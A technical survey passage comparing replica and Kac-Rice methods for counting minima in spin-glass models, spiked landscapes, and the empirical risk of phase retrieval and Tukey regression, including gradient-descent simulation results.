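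Fixing the overlap at its edge value would not repair the calculation. The copies would then settle at the lowest-energy configurations with that overlap. Ros and colleagues point out that the energy at these configurations still has a slope in the direction of the signal, so they are not minima of the full landscape.

The disagreement grows with the signal. At $r=0.9$, the replica solution with nonzero overlap remains stable until the complexity reaches 0.0345. By the same equations, it loses stability at 0.0018 for $r=1.5$ and at 0.00005 for $r=2$. The threshold states on the equator have a complexity of 0.0493 at all three values of $r$.

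### Minima with one flat direction

At $r=3$ the landscape has an isolated global minimum near the signal, with its mirror image, and a band of poor minima around the equator. The band's upper limit now comes from an outlier in the Hessian. If we measure curvature per unit of $x$, as in the replica calculation, the semicircle at a critical point on the equator has its centre at $-4\epsilon$ and half-width 4.90. The signal adds a curvature of $-r$ along its own direction. By the BBP rule an outlier leaves the semicircle once $r$ exceeds half the half-width, which is 2.449, and it sits at

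$$\lambda_{\rm out}=-4\epsilon-r-\frac6r.$$

For $r=3$ this is $-4\epsilon-5$, so critical points on the equator are minima only when $\epsilon<-1.25$, although the semicircle alone would allow minima up to $\epsilon=-1.2247$. Maillard and colleagues use a similar outlier to determine when local minima in phase retrieval become unstable.

The outlying Hessian eigenvalue is lower away from the equator. At an energy of $-1.266$ it reaches zero at an overlap of about 0.18, and critical points with a larger overlap are saddles with one downhill direction. The complexity rises from 0.0033 on the equator to a maximum of 0.0050 at that same overlap, so the most numerous minima at this energy have one zero Hessian eigenvalue and the rest positive. The replica method returns the minima on the equator, which are more than ten million times rarer for $N=10{,}000$. Ros and colleagues find agreement only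 above about $-1.255$, where the most numerous minima are so close to the equator that the two complexities differ by less than 0.0002.

The complexity is stationary in the overlap at 0.18, so the argument about edges does not explain why the replica method misses these minima. Ros and colleagues attribute the failure to the barriers around such minima, which stay finite as $N$ grows. Monasson's method needs barriers that grow with $N$ to keep the copies in one valley. Thermal motion carries the copies over a finite barrier at any positive temperature, so these minima are not the zero-temperature limit of any stable state. A method that cools stable states therefore cannot find them.

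### An older dispute about the same minima

Spin-glass theorists had already encountered minima with one flat direction. In 1980 Alan Bray and Michael Moore counted the states of the standard spin-glass model, in which every variable is $\pm 1$ and every pair interacts. They counted stationary points of the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) free energy, a function of the variables' average values whose minima represent the states at a given temperature. They found exponentially many. Jorge Kurchan later pointed out that their solution violates a symmetry of the equations, and more than twenty years after the 1980 count others worked out a solution that respects it and gives a much smaller complexity. In *On Spin-Glass Complexity*, Crisanti, Leuzzi and colleagues carried out the symmetric calculation with full RSB and concluded that it rules out exponentially many states in this model.

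The earliest spin-glass counts leave out the absolute value of the Hessian determinant, so each stationary point counts as +1 or −1 depending on the determinant's sign. Physicists then write the determinant as an integral over anticommuting variables, whose product changes sign when we swap two of them. The resulting integral does not change under a transformation that mixes these variables with the ordinary ones, a symmetry called supersymmetry.

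Parisi's lecture notes *Computing the number of metastable states in infinite-range models* explain this more plainly. If we apply a small force $h$ to the system, we can predict how far a stationary point moves by multiplying $h$ by the inverse of the Hessian. We can also solve the equations again with the force present and measure how far the set of solutions has shifted. The symmetry is equivalent to these two answers agreeing, which requires every stationary point without the force to correspond to exactly one when the force is present.

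The function $f(x)=x^3/3-ax$ shows how this can fail. It has a minimum at $\sqrt a$ and a maximum at $-\sqrt a$, and with a force $h$ the stationary points satisfy $x^2=a+h$. For $a=1$ and $h=-0.0002$, the inverse second derivative correctly predicts that the minimum moves by $-0.0001$. For $a=0.0001$, the minimum is at 0.01, and the inverse second derivative predicts that the same force moves it to zero. But $a+h$ is now negative, so the minimum and maximum have merged and disappeared, leaving no stationary points. In many dimensions, the partner of a fragile minimum is a saddle with one downhill direction. If a landscape is full of such pairs, its stationary points before and after a small force can't be matched one-to-one, so a calculation that imposes the symmetry leaves the pairs out.

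Fragile pairs also resolve a paradox in Bray and Moore's result. By a theorem of Morse, the signs of all stationary points of the TAP free energy sum to exactly one. Bray and Moore's calculation drops the absolute value of the Hessian determinant, so it should give this sum, yet it gives an exponentially large number. A minimum and its partner saddle contribute $+1$ and $-1$, so any number of pairs adds nothing to the sum. Parisi and Rizzo showed in *On Supersymmetry Breaking in the Computation of the Complexity* that the factor multiplying the exponential vanishes at every order in $1/N$ at each value of the free energy, extending an argument that Kurchan had made for the total. They also proved that the Hessian in Bray and Moore's solution has an isolated eigenvalue equal to zero. Numerical work that Parisi reviews found that most stationary points come in pairs at a distance of order $N^{-1/2}$,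 which merge as $N$ grows.

Simulations in *Numerical study of metastable states in Ising spin glasses* also gave a complexity compatible with Bray and Moore's calculation of the number of states. By 2004 physicists broadly agreed that the states of the standard spin-glass model break the symmetry and that those of the pure spherical p-spin model respect it.

A single landscape can contain states of both kinds. Annibale, Gualdi and Cavagna (2004), in *Coexistence of supersymmetric and supersymmetry-breaking states in spherical spin-glasses*, added a weak 4-spin energy to the spherical 3-spin model and used an annealed calculation to count the states at a fixed temperature. At low free energy the symmetric solution is stable, and the states are ordinary minima with large barriers around them. At a threshold free energy the stability switches, and above it the states break the symmetry. If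 we follow the symmetric solution past this point, it turns back towards lower free energy with a negative stability parameter, as the false replica solution does.

Their result shows that in the pure p-spin model the switch happens at the highest energy of any minimum, so there are no minima above it for the symmetric count to miss. In the standard spin-glass model it happens at the ground state, so the symmetric count misses all the exponentially many states above it. The replica method with ordinary groups of copies gives the same complexity as the symmetric TAP solution, so it misses the same states. The minima it misses at $r=3$ belong to this family. At $r=0.9$ the missing minima have a whole band of eigenvalues reaching down to zero.

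### When one step of symmetry breaking is not enough

A 1RSB count can also be wrong because it groups the copies too simply. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan's 2-spin landscape with a weak 4-spin term needs full RSB. Its correct energy is $-1.059384$, while replica symmetry gives $-1.060660$ and one step of RSB gives $-1.059393$, so one step removes more than 99 per cent of the replica-symmetric error.

The one-step complexity is much less reliable than the one-step energy. In this landscape, a one-step solution passes the replicon test only if $\chi$ is below 0.853. At the one-step ground state $\chi$ is 0.859, and it increases as we lower $\mu$ to reach higher-energy minima, so every one-step solution with positive complexity fails the test. The equations still give a smooth curve of complexity against energy, so we need the replicon test to see that the curve does not describe stable minima.

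A model whose ground state needs only one step of replica symmetry breaking can still need full RSB at higher energies. When the variables of the p-spin model can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the states change from 1RSB to full RSB as their free energy rises, according to a result that Annibale and colleagues cite. They expect the threshold free energy to fall as the temperature is lowered, until it reaches the ground state at the temperature where the equilibrium states begin to need full RSB. Checking the replicon only at the ground state would not detect this change at higher energies.

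### Can the method be repaired?

Ros and colleagues object to the replica method in its usual form, but think the method "could be probably amended". The most developed amendment for fragile minima goes back to Bray and Moore in 1978. It divides the $m$ copies into groups of $m+K$ and $-K$, then lets $K$ go to infinity. The negative group size makes sense only after the continuation from whole numbers. In *Marginal States in Mean Field Glasses*, Müller, Leuzzi and Crisanti explained what the two groups represent by solving a toy model of one particle in a random field. One group sits in a minimum and the other on the neighbouring saddle, and the two positions merge as $K$ grows. For the standard spin-glass model, the two-group calculation reproduces Bray and Moore's complexity.

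Parisi describes two other routes. One explicitly tracks the solutions that appear and disappear as variables are added to the system. The other adds a small term that suppresses stationary points with a zero eigenvalue, then removes the term at the end of the calculation. Both give the symmetry-breaking result.

Adding more steps of symmetry breaking improves the description of the deepest states and can converge quickly, as the energies above show. It does not recover fragile minima, because Crisanti, Leuzzi and colleagues already used full RSB in the symmetric calculation that found no exponentially large number of states.

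The two-group calculation assumes a single flat direction, which fits the minima at $r=3$. Müller and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods apply to states with many nearly flat directions, none of which stands out. The minima missing at $r=0.9$ are of that type, and their Kac-Rice count has no established replica counterpart.

In both of Ros and colleagues' examples, the uncorrected replica result is a lower bound on the true complexity, because the minima it counts on the equator exist and their complexity is correct. *Zero-Temperature Limit of the SUSY-breaking Complexity in Diluted Spin-Glass Models* describes a similar situation in spin glasses where each variable interacts with only a few others. Marginal states are the most numerous there, but non-marginal states also exist, with a lower complexity.

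## How do the two methods treat a loss that is a sum over data?

The landscapes counted so far are Gaussian functions, meaning that their values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. An empirical risk does not have this property, even when all the data are Gaussian. In phase retrieval, the prediction $y_i$ is Gaussian, but the penalty is a fourth-degree polynomial in $y_i$, and the average of $n$ such penalties is never negative.

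For large $n$, the risk at any $\theta$ chosen in advance is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. With $a=1$ in the phase-retrieval penalty, the risk at such a point on the equator is close to 1.93, but Maillard and colleagues put the most numerous minima on the equator at a risk of about 0.096 when $a=1$ and $\alpha=3$. The probability that a point chosen in advance has a risk this low is exponentially small, and the central limit theorem does not give the right rate for events that rare. The Kac-Rice formula depends on the correct rate because it multiplies this small probability by an exponentially large number of places where a minimum could be.

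### Fixing the predictions first

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, got around the problem by splitting each data vector into two parts. The components of $x_i$ along $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ determine the labels, that is, the prediction $y_i$ and the true value $y_i^*$. The other $d-2$ components form a vector $z_i$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, whatever the labels are. If $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ denote the first and second derivatives of the penalty with respect to $y$, the gradient in those $d-2$ directions is

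$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(y_i,y_i^*)\,z_i .$$

Once we fix the labels, the coefficients are constants and the gradient is Gaussian. Each component has variance $A/n$, where $A$ is the average of $\ell'^2$ over the data. The Hessian is a sum of the matrices $z_iz_i^\top$ with known weights $\ell''$, minus a constant shift $t$ that comes from the sphere constraint and equals the average of $y\,\ell'$. Random matrix theory gives the Hessian's eigenvalue distribution. Requiring the gradient to vanish changes the $z_i$ slightly, but the resulting change in the Hessian has low rank, so it doesn't affect the bulk of the eigenvalues.

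The only remaining gradient component is the one towards the signal. It depends only on the labels and vanishes when the average of $(y^*-qy)\,\ell'$ is zero.

Everything now depends on the labels only through their distribution $\nu$, so we need the probability of each $\nu$. For a $\theta$ chosen in advance, the labels are $n$ independent draws from the Gaussian law $\gamma_q$ with variances one and correlation $q$. By a result known as Sanov's theorem, the probability that the draws look like $\nu$ instead is about $e^{-nH(\nu|\gamma_q)}$, where

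$$H(\nu|\gamma_q)=\int \log\frac{d\nu}{d\gamma_q}\,d\nu$$

is the relative entropy. A fair coin gives a simple example. The relative entropy of 60 per cent heads is 0.020, so 1,000 tosses come out that way with a probability of about $e^{-20}$.

### The formula and its terms

The annealed complexity of critical points at overlap $q$ and loss $e$ is the largest value that any label law can achieve:

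$$\Sigma_{\rm tot}(q,e)=\frac{1+\log\alpha}2+\frac12\log(1-q^2)+\sup_\nu\Big[-\frac12\log A(\nu)+\kappa(\nu)-\alpha H(\nu|\gamma_q)\Big].$$

The supremum runs over all $\nu$ whose average penalty is $e$ and whose gradient towards the signal is zero.

| Term | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| $\frac12(1+\log\alpha)$ | area of the sphere, and the scale $1/n$ of the gradient's variance |
| $\frac12\log(1-q^2)$ | points at overlap $q$ cover less of the sphere |
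| $-\frac12\log A(\nu)$ | a gradient with large fluctuations is less likely to be near zero |
| $\kappa(\nu)$ | growth rate of the Hessian's determinant, the average of $\log\lvert\lambda\rvert$ over its eigenvalues |
| $-\alpha H(\nu\vert\gamma_q)$ | the improbability of data that give the label law $\nu$ |

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli checked the formula on a case with a known answer, the loss $\ell(y)=y^2$ without a signal. The risk is then a quadratic form in $\theta$, like the p-spin energy with $p=2$, so the complexity must be zero. The loss at each critical point is an eigenvalue, and these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. For $\alpha=4$ we can evaluate the terms at two losses within the range of this law, and in both cases the best label law is a Gaussian whose variance equals the loss.

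| Term | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac12(1+\log\alpha)$ | 1.1931 | 1.1931 |
| $-\frac12\log A$ | −0.6931 | −1.0397 |
| $\kappa$ | −0.5000 | 0.4603 |
| $-\alpha H$ | 0 | −0.6137 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

At loss 2, the predictions must be larger than usual, which is improbable, and the gradient fluctuates more. The larger determinant exactly offsets both effects.

The relative entropy is multiplied by $\alpha$, the number of data points per parameter, so an unusual label law becomes less probable as $\alpha$ grows. Minima with a low loss need an unusual label law, because their predictions must be close to the true values up to sign even when $\theta$ is orthogonal to the signal. Additional data therefore removes these minima.

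The average count can mislead partly because the relative entropy also covers the true values $y_i^*$. The supremum may pick a $\nu$ under which the true values are not Gaussian, although in a typical large dataset they are. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli also derived a quenched formula, using the replicated Kac-Rice method and replica symmetry. This formula takes the average over the true value outside the logarithm, so the true values keep their Gaussian distribution. It has about ten scalar unknowns and an unknown function of two variables. Their numerical results for phase retrieval use the annealed formula.

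### From a distribution to eight numbers

A supremum over all distributions of two variables is hard to compute, mostly because $\kappa$ depends on $\nu$ through the whole Hessian spectrum. Maillard and colleagues removed this obstacle for Hessians without negative bulk eigenvalues. Let $\chi$ be the average of $1/\lambda$ over the Hessian's eigenvalues, divided by $\alpha$. It is the counterpart, for a single prediction, of $\chi$ in the p-spin model. In terms of $\chi$,

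$$\kappa(\nu)=\alpha\,\mathbb E_\nu\log(1+\chi\ell'')-\alpha\chi\,\mathbb E_\nu[y\,\ell']-\log(\alpha\chi)-1 .$$

The right value of $\chi$ satisfies three conditions. The factor $1+\chi\ell''$ must not be negative for any label that occurs, $\chi$ must solve the equation for the average inverse eigenvalue, and

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_\nu\!\left[\Big(\frac{\chi\ell''}{1+\chi\ell''}\Big)^2\right]\le 1 .$$

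The inequality excludes a second root of the equation, like the false root for $\chi$ in the p-spin model.

If we hold $\chi$ and $A$ fixed, every term in the supremum except the relative entropy is an average over $\nu$. The distribution that maximises $\mathbb E_\nu[L]-\alpha H(\nu|\gamma)$ is proportional to $\gamma\,e^{L/\alpha}$, just as a Boltzmann distribution balances energy against entropy. Each constraint on $\nu$ adds a multiplier to $L$. There are six multipliers, so with $\chi$ and $A$ we solve for eight numbers instead of a distribution. The problem for the multipliers is convex, so a standard solver finds them reliably, and an outer search adjusts $\chi$ and $A$. One solution takes about a minute on a laptop.

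The label law comes out of the same calculation. If the Hessian's bulk stays above zero, it is

$$\nu\;\propto\;\gamma_q\,(1+\chi\ell'')\,\exp\!\Big[-\frac{\ell'^2}{2\alpha A}-\chi\,y\,\ell'-\lambda_e\,\ell-\lambda_c\,(y^*-qy)\,\ell'\Big],$$

where $\lambda_e$ fixes the loss and $\lambda_c$ makes the gradient towards the signal vanish. With $\lambda_e=0$ the formula describes the most numerous minima at that overlap. From $\nu$ we obtain the Hessian's bulk. Before the shift by $t$, the average $G(z)$ of $1/(\lambda-z)$ solves

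$$z=-\frac1G+\mathbb E_\nu\!\left[\frac{\ell''}{1+G\,\ell''/\alpha}\right],$$

and the imaginary part of $G$ just above the real axis, divided by $\pi$, is the density of eigenvalues.

When the count includes critical points of every kind, $\chi$ becomes a complex number and the solver is less reliable. Maillard and colleagues found a narrow range of sample ratios in which the solver can reach two different solutions. When they started at $\alpha=3.0$ and added data, it followed a branch with low loss until about $\alpha=3.4$ and then jumped to one with higher loss. They found no second solution when they counted only minima.

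### Four counts in a chain

The formula for $\Sigma_{\rm tot}$ counts critical points of all kinds, while training depends on the minima. Maillard and colleagues arrange four complexities in order:

$$\Sigma_0\;\le\;\tilde\Sigma_0\;\le\;\Sigma_{\rm sub}\;\le\;\Sigma_{\rm tot}.$$

True minima have complexity $\Sigma_0$, for which there is no formula. The count behind $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ keeps only label laws for which the bulk of the Hessian has no negative part, so it also admits every saddle whose number of downhill directions is a vanishing fraction of $d$. The refined count $\tilde\Sigma_0$ also requires non-negative curvature along the signal:

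$$\mathbb E_\nu\!\left[\ell''\,\frac{(y^*-qy)^2}{1-q^2}-y\,\ell'\right]\ge0 .$$

This is a condition on an average over $\nu$, so it costs only one of the six multipliers.

At the equator the refinement makes a large difference. The expected risk, which is the average penalty under $\gamma_q$, depends on $\theta$ only through $q$, so it is constant along the equator. Its slope towards the signal is also zero there, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ have the same risk. So only the random part of the risk determines where the critical points on the equator lie, however much data we have. That part shrinks as $n$ grows, but making a random landscape shallower does not reduce its number of critical points. This explains why Maillard and colleagues found numerically that $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ stays positive on the equator at every finite $\alpha$. However, the expected risk curves downward towards the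 signal, with a curvature of about $-4.98$ for $a=1$. With enough data the random part cannot offset this curvature, and all these points are saddles that lead towards the signal. For $a=0.01$, the refined complexity equals $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$ up to $\alpha\approx7.0$. Above that the new condition takes effect, and the refined complexity falls to zero at $\alpha\approx7.5$.

The refined count can still include saddles, because a matrix can have positive curvature along one direction and a negative eigenvalue along another. For example, the $2\times2$ matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ has curvature 1 along both axes, but its eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$. To find such cases, Maillard and colleagues insert the predicted $\nu$ into a separate equation for the outlier.

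### When all minima have the same label law

The 2019 proof assumes that the Hessian almost never has eigenvalues very close to zero, which is hard to verify. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2026) removes this assumption by treating the $n$ predictions $v_i$ as unknowns alongside the $d$ parameters. A critical point solves two sets of equations, $\sum_i x_i\,\ell'(v_i)=0$ and $v_i=x_i\cdot\theta$. For any fixed $\theta$ and $v$, both are linear in the data, so the enlarged system is Gaussian although the risk is not. However, its solutions lie on a curved surface, on which the gradient components along $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ vanish.

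Asgari and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average number of local minima that covers models with several hidden directions, such as two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons. The bound counts the same points as $\Sigma_{\rm sub}$, and they expect it to be exact if the Hessian has no negative outliers. They restrict the label noise to its typical distribution, which removes one source of unrepresentative datasets from the average.

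In the best case, the growth rate is zero at a single label law and negative at every other, which Asgari and colleagues call rate trivialization. By Markov's inequality, all local minima then have that label law in the limit, and therefore the same loss and the same distance from the signal. There could still be more than one minimum. They showed that rate trivialization holds for convex losses. This does not follow simply from a strictly convex loss having at most one minimum, because the upper bound on the average number of minima could still be loose.

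The limiting law has a simple description. Each prediction is the proximal map of a Gaussian number, the same map that appears in the theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues on the global minimum. We can see why from the label law above. At the equator, where symmetry makes $\lambda_c$ zero, we define a field

$$h=y+\chi\,\ell'(y,y^*),$$

so that $1+\chi\ell''$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $y$. The factor $1+\chi\ell''$ thus converts a density in $h$ into a density in $y$. If every prediction has $1+\chi\ell''>0$, the equation for $\chi$ reduces to $\chi(\chi+\lambda_e)=1/(\alpha A)$. Completing the square then gives

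$$\nu\,dy\;\propto\;e^{-h^2/2}\,\exp\!\Big[-\lambda_e\Big(\ell(y,y^*)+\frac{(y-h)^2}{2\chi}\Big)\Big]\,dh .$$

For $\lambda_e=0$ the field is an ordinary Gaussian number, and $y$ minimises $\ell(y,y^*)+(y-h)^2/(2\chi)$, which is the proximal map.

Montanari and Saeed extended rate trivialization to non-convex losses. For Gaussian data vectors, they independently reduced the count to a few scalars and proved that, under conditions on the loss, trivialization occurs once $\alpha$ exceeds a constant. Earlier general results required the number of data points per parameter to grow like $\log d$. Maillard and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which Tsironis and Moustakas derived equations for the average number of critical points for structured data.

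### A test with Tukey regression

Montanari and Saeed test a linear model $y_i=x_i\cdot\theta^*+w_i$ whose noise $w_i$ contains a few very large errors. The Tukey loss of a prediction error $t$ behaves like $t^2/2$ when $t$ is small and is constant once $|t|$ exceeds a cutoff $\kappa$, so errors beyond the cutoff contribute nothing to the gradient. With $\kappa=1$, the loss's second derivative has a minimum of $-0.8$. In the simulations, 98 per cent of the noise values are $\pm A_0$ and the rest are $\pm10A_0$. $A_0$ is about 0.35 at the noise level they study most closely, where the signal's squared length is 2.73 times the noise variance.

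They solved the equations for the limiting label law numerically and, at this noise level, found a solution only when the sample ratio $\alpha$ was above about 5. As $\alpha$ falls towards 5, the quantity $\alpha\,\mathbb E_\nu[(\chi\ell''/(1+\chi\ell''))^2]$ rises to one and the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk reaches zero. They conjecture that trivialization sets in exactly at this threshold. Their theorem is much weaker, since for this loss and noise it gives no guarantee below roughly 1,250 data points per parameter.

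The conjectured point is also where the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable. In that solution a prediction is a function $y(h)$ of its Gaussian field, and the replicon is positive if

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(dy/dh-1)^2\big]<1 .$$

Since $dy/dh=1/(1+\chi\ell'')$, the left side is the quantity that reaches one at $\alpha\approx5$. Montanari and Saeed call their condition analogous to the replicon condition, and for this class of losses the two are the same inequality. Vilucchio and colleagues' proof of their formula for the global minimum also requires this condition, so the proof stops applying at the point where other minima are expected to appear.

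To test the conjecture, Montanari and Saeed generated 30 datasets with $d=200$ for each combination of sample ratio and noise level, and ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each dataset. The runs ended at the same point above the predicted curve and at different points below it. The change appears close to the curve, although a simulation with $d=200$ cannot locate it precisely. A second experiment, with $n=10{,}000$ and 50 datasets, measured the smallest Hessian eigenvalue where gradient descent stopped. This eigenvalue followed the predicted lower edge and came very close to zero as $\alpha$ approached 5.

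Trivialization holds only within a certain distance of the signal. Far away, most prediction errors exceed the cutoff, so the loss is nearly flat. The average number of minima there can grow exponentially even for large $\alpha$, but these minima have a much higher loss.

### The replica version of the label law

The replica method reaches a label law without counting critical points. In Monasson's construction $m$ copies of $\theta$ sit in the same valley, so their predictions for one data point are nearly equal. Each copy's prediction fluctuates around a shared field $h$ with variance $\chi/\beta$, and the copy contributes a weight

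$$\exp\!\Big[-\beta\Big(\ell(y,y^*)+\frac{(y-h)^2}{2\chi}\Big)\Big].$$

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the minimiser $y(h)$ of the bracket contributes, and we write $M(h)$ for the minimum. The $m$ copies contribute a factor $e^{-\beta mM(h)}=e^{-\mu M(h)}$, so the field $h$ is no longer Gaussian. On the equator, if different valleys are orthogonal, the density of $h$ for a given true value is proportional to $e^{-h^2/2-\mu M(h)}$. The 1RSB label law is the distribution of $y(h)$ under this density.

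The replica density has the same form as the Kac-Rice law after completing the square, with $\mu$ in place of $\lambda_e$. The equation for $\chi$ is also the same in both cases, $\chi(\chi+\mu)=1/(\alpha A)$, and resembles $\chi(\chi+\mu)=2/p$ in the p-spin model. One difference is that the replica calculation normalises the density separately for each $y^*$ and leaves the true values Gaussian, while the annealed Kac-Rice law normalises once over both variables, so it can favour some true values over others.

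### Predictions that the replica method leaves out

A more serious difference appears when the expression that $y$ minimises has two valleys, because the minimiser then jumps as the field varies. In the earlier phase-retrieval example, with $y^*=1$, $a=1$ and $\chi=1$, it jumps from $-0.71$ to $0.71$. No field gives a prediction between these values, so the 1RSB law assigns probability zero to the interval between them.

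The Kac-Rice law excludes a smaller range of predictions. It requires $1+\chi\ell''\ge0$, so $y$ has to be a local minimum of the single-point expression for some field, but not necessarily the deepest. At $\chi=1$ this allows every prediction with $|y|\ge0.41$. For example, it allows $y=0.6$, which corresponds to $h=-0.17$. At that field the valley with positive $y$ still exists, but the one with negative $y$ is deeper.

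| $\chi$ | 1RSB: smallest $\lvert y\rvert$ | 1RSB: smallest $\ell''$ | Kac-Rice: smallest $\lvert y\rvert$ | Kac-Rice: smallest $\ell''$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −1 | 0.24 | −1.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For this penalty the replica gap is always $\sqrt3$ times as wide as the Kac-Rice gap, whatever the values of $a$ and $y^*$.

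Both kinds of prediction can belong to real minima. A data vector has length about $\sqrt d$, so with $d=512$ a displacement of $\theta$ by about 0.06 can change one prediction from $-0.71$ to $0.71$. The full risk can therefore have two minima that almost coincide and differ mainly in the sign of a single prediction. Their total losses $n\hat R$ differ by an amount of order one, and the barrier between them does not grow with $d$, so copies at any positive temperature cross it, as they do for the fragile minima of the p-spin model with a signal. The replica method treats the two minima as one state and keeps the lower one, while the Kac-Rice formula counts both.

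The jump also makes the 1RSB solution unstable. The replicon condition for stability contains the average of $(dy/dh-1)^2$. If we smooth a jump of height $\Delta$ over a small width $w$, the slope is about $\Delta/w$ for a fraction of fields proportional to $w$, so the average grows like $1/w$ and diverges as $w \to 0$. A 1RSB solution whose map jumps at a field with nonzero density is therefore always unstable, and describing the landscape requires further steps of symmetry breaking.

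In the Kac-Rice formula, excluded predictions instead force the lower edge of the bulk to sit exactly at zero. Near the edge of the allowed range, the density of predictions is proportional to $1+\chi\ell''$ if the bulk stays above zero, and the average of $1/(1+\chi\ell'')^2$ in the condition on $\chi$ then diverges logarithmically. When the bulk reaches zero, one of the other multipliers becomes positive and makes the density vanish much faster at the edge of the allowed range. In phase retrieval, $\ell''$ comes arbitrarily close to $-4$ for large true values, so some predictions are excluded whenever $\chi$ exceeds $\frac14$. This fits the numerical results of Maillard and colleagues, who found that the most numerous minima are marginal at every sample ratio they examined near the point where minima disappear.

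An error in the label law carries over to the Hessian, because both methods compute the bulk from the values of $\ell''$ that occur under $\nu$. At $\chi=1$ the 1RSB law has no data points with $y^*=1$ and $\ell''$ below 1, while the Kac-Rice law includes values down to $-1$. The 1RSB spectrum also does not reproduce its own $\chi$. If we build the Hessian from the 1RSB label law, average its inverse eigenvalues and divide by $\alpha$, we get a different value, because the replica equation for $\chi$ includes the jumps in a prediction's response to its field, whereas the Hessian measures only the curvature inside one valley.

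## Which method describes the minima that gradient descent reaches?

Phase retrieval allows a direct test of the two label laws, because we can record the prediction and the true value for every data point whenever gradient descent gets stuck. Maillard and colleagues tested the Kac-Rice law this way, using the penalty with $a=0.01$ in $d=512$ dimensions. Their learning rate was $2\times10^{-4}$, small enough that reducing it further did not change how often runs found the signal. They ran gradient descent 1,000 to 2,400 times for each combination of sample ratio and starting overlap, with new data and a new starting point each time.

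### Holding the overlap fixed

From a random start, gradient descent at this size often leaves the equator before it reaches any of the minima there. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, traced this to the Hessian early in the run. For $a=1$ and any $\alpha$ above 1.13, the Hessian at a random point has a negative outlier whose eigenvector points partly towards the signal. When $\alpha$ is above about 6.55, a downhill direction towards the signal remains when the loss levels off, and gradient descent escapes along it. For $\alpha$ between 1.13 and 6.55, the outlier moves back into the bulk as the loss falls, and the downhill direction disappears after a time that does not depend on $d$.

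While this direction exists, the overlap grows exponentially from about $1/\sqrt d$. In the limit of large $d$, the overlap is still negligible when the direction disappears, and the run ends at a minimum on the equator. At $d=512$, the overlap starts at about 0.04 and needs to grow only 23-fold to reach one, which takes about three time constants. Six time constants would require $d = 512^2$, or about 262,000. It is therefore impractical to reach the limit that the formulas describe by simulating larger systems.

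Maillard and colleagues instead use a method that Bonnaire and colleagues devised. For the first 60,000 steps, they reset the overlap to its starting value after every step, while gradient descent lowers the loss in all other directions. They then release the overlap and run up to 108,000 ordinary steps. The release matters because a run with the overlap fixed can stop at a point that is not a minimum of the full loss, since the gradient there can still have a component towards the signal.

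After the release, some runs find the signal. Others stop at a minimum, and those that started with a positive overlap often end with a larger overlap. Maillard and colleagues therefore keep only the runs that end within 0.05 of the overlap used in the Kac-Rice calculation. Their sample consists of minima that trap gradient descent, and the share of runs that end in such minima shrinks as $\alpha$ grows.

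### How the trapped runs compare with the Kac-Rice prediction

The Kac-Rice formula gives a band of losses in which minima exist, and a typical loss at which they are most numerous. Maillard and colleagues compared both with the average loss of the trapped gradient descent runs at overlaps 0, 0.1 and 0.2, for a range of sample ratios. The average is always inside the band and close to the typical loss. Maillard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent gets stuck in common minima rather than rare ones.

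Deeper minima exist away from the equator. For $a=1$ and $\alpha=3$, the annealed complexity at half the typical equatorial loss is positive only in a band of overlaps with the signal that excludes zero. A run that settles on the equator therefore misses minima that have a much lower loss and are closer to the signal.

For overlap zero, Maillard and colleagues also compared three simulated distributions with their predictions at $\alpha=3.5$ and $\alpha=4.5$. The histogram of Hessian eigenvalues follows the predicted density in the bulk and in the tails. The histogram of the second derivatives $\ell''$ also follows its prediction, apart from a small mismatch at zero. The simulated and predicted label distributions look the same by eye. A second set of simulations with $a=1$ gave similar agreement.

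The mismatch at zero occurs where the predicted density of $\ell''$ has a singularity that the simulated sample does not resolve. The singularity arises because $\ell''=(12y^2-4y^{*2})/(a+y^{*2})$ is saddle-shaped near $y=y^*=0$, and the density of the values of a saddle-shaped function of two variables diverges logarithmically at the height of the saddle. The denominator confines this region to true values of about $\sqrt a=0.1$ or less. About 8 per cent of data points have true values that small, or about 140 of the 1,792 points in a dataset at $\alpha=3.5$. A histogram flattens such a narrow spike, so the mismatch is not evidence against the label law.

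### Why the label law is a demanding test

At a random point on the equator, $y$ and $y^*$ are independent Gaussian variables. At the minima, the predictions cluster around $y^*$ and $-y^*$, although $\theta$ is still orthogonal to the signal. Gradient descent has fitted the 512 parameters to 1,792 data points as well as it can without learning anything about $\theta^*$.

The label law is a stricter test of a theory than the loss, because it is a function of two variables, while the loss is one number that a theory could get right by accident. The Kac-Rice calculation has no free parameters, because $\alpha$, $a$ and $q$ determine all its multipliers. At the minima, the label law is also far from the Gaussian starting point, so a theory that captured only small corrections to a Gaussian would clearly fail.

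The other comparisons add less evidence than they seem to, because the label law determines the loss, the second derivatives and the bulk of the Hessian. If the law is right, these should be right too. The Hessian comparison also tests the assumption that the components of the data vectors orthogonal to $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ still behave like independent noise at a minimum that gradient descent reaches.

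The agreement at $\alpha=4.5$ is less straightforward. Maillard and colleagues calculate that a negative outlier eigenvalue makes even the lowest minima on the equator unstable when $\alpha$ exceeds about 4.39. If that is right, the runs trapped at $\alpha=4.5$ are stable only because the dimension is finite, and the formula there counts saddles with one downhill direction. Comparing the distributions is still meaningful because a single eigenvalue changes neither the bulk nor the label law.

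### What is known about the replica prediction

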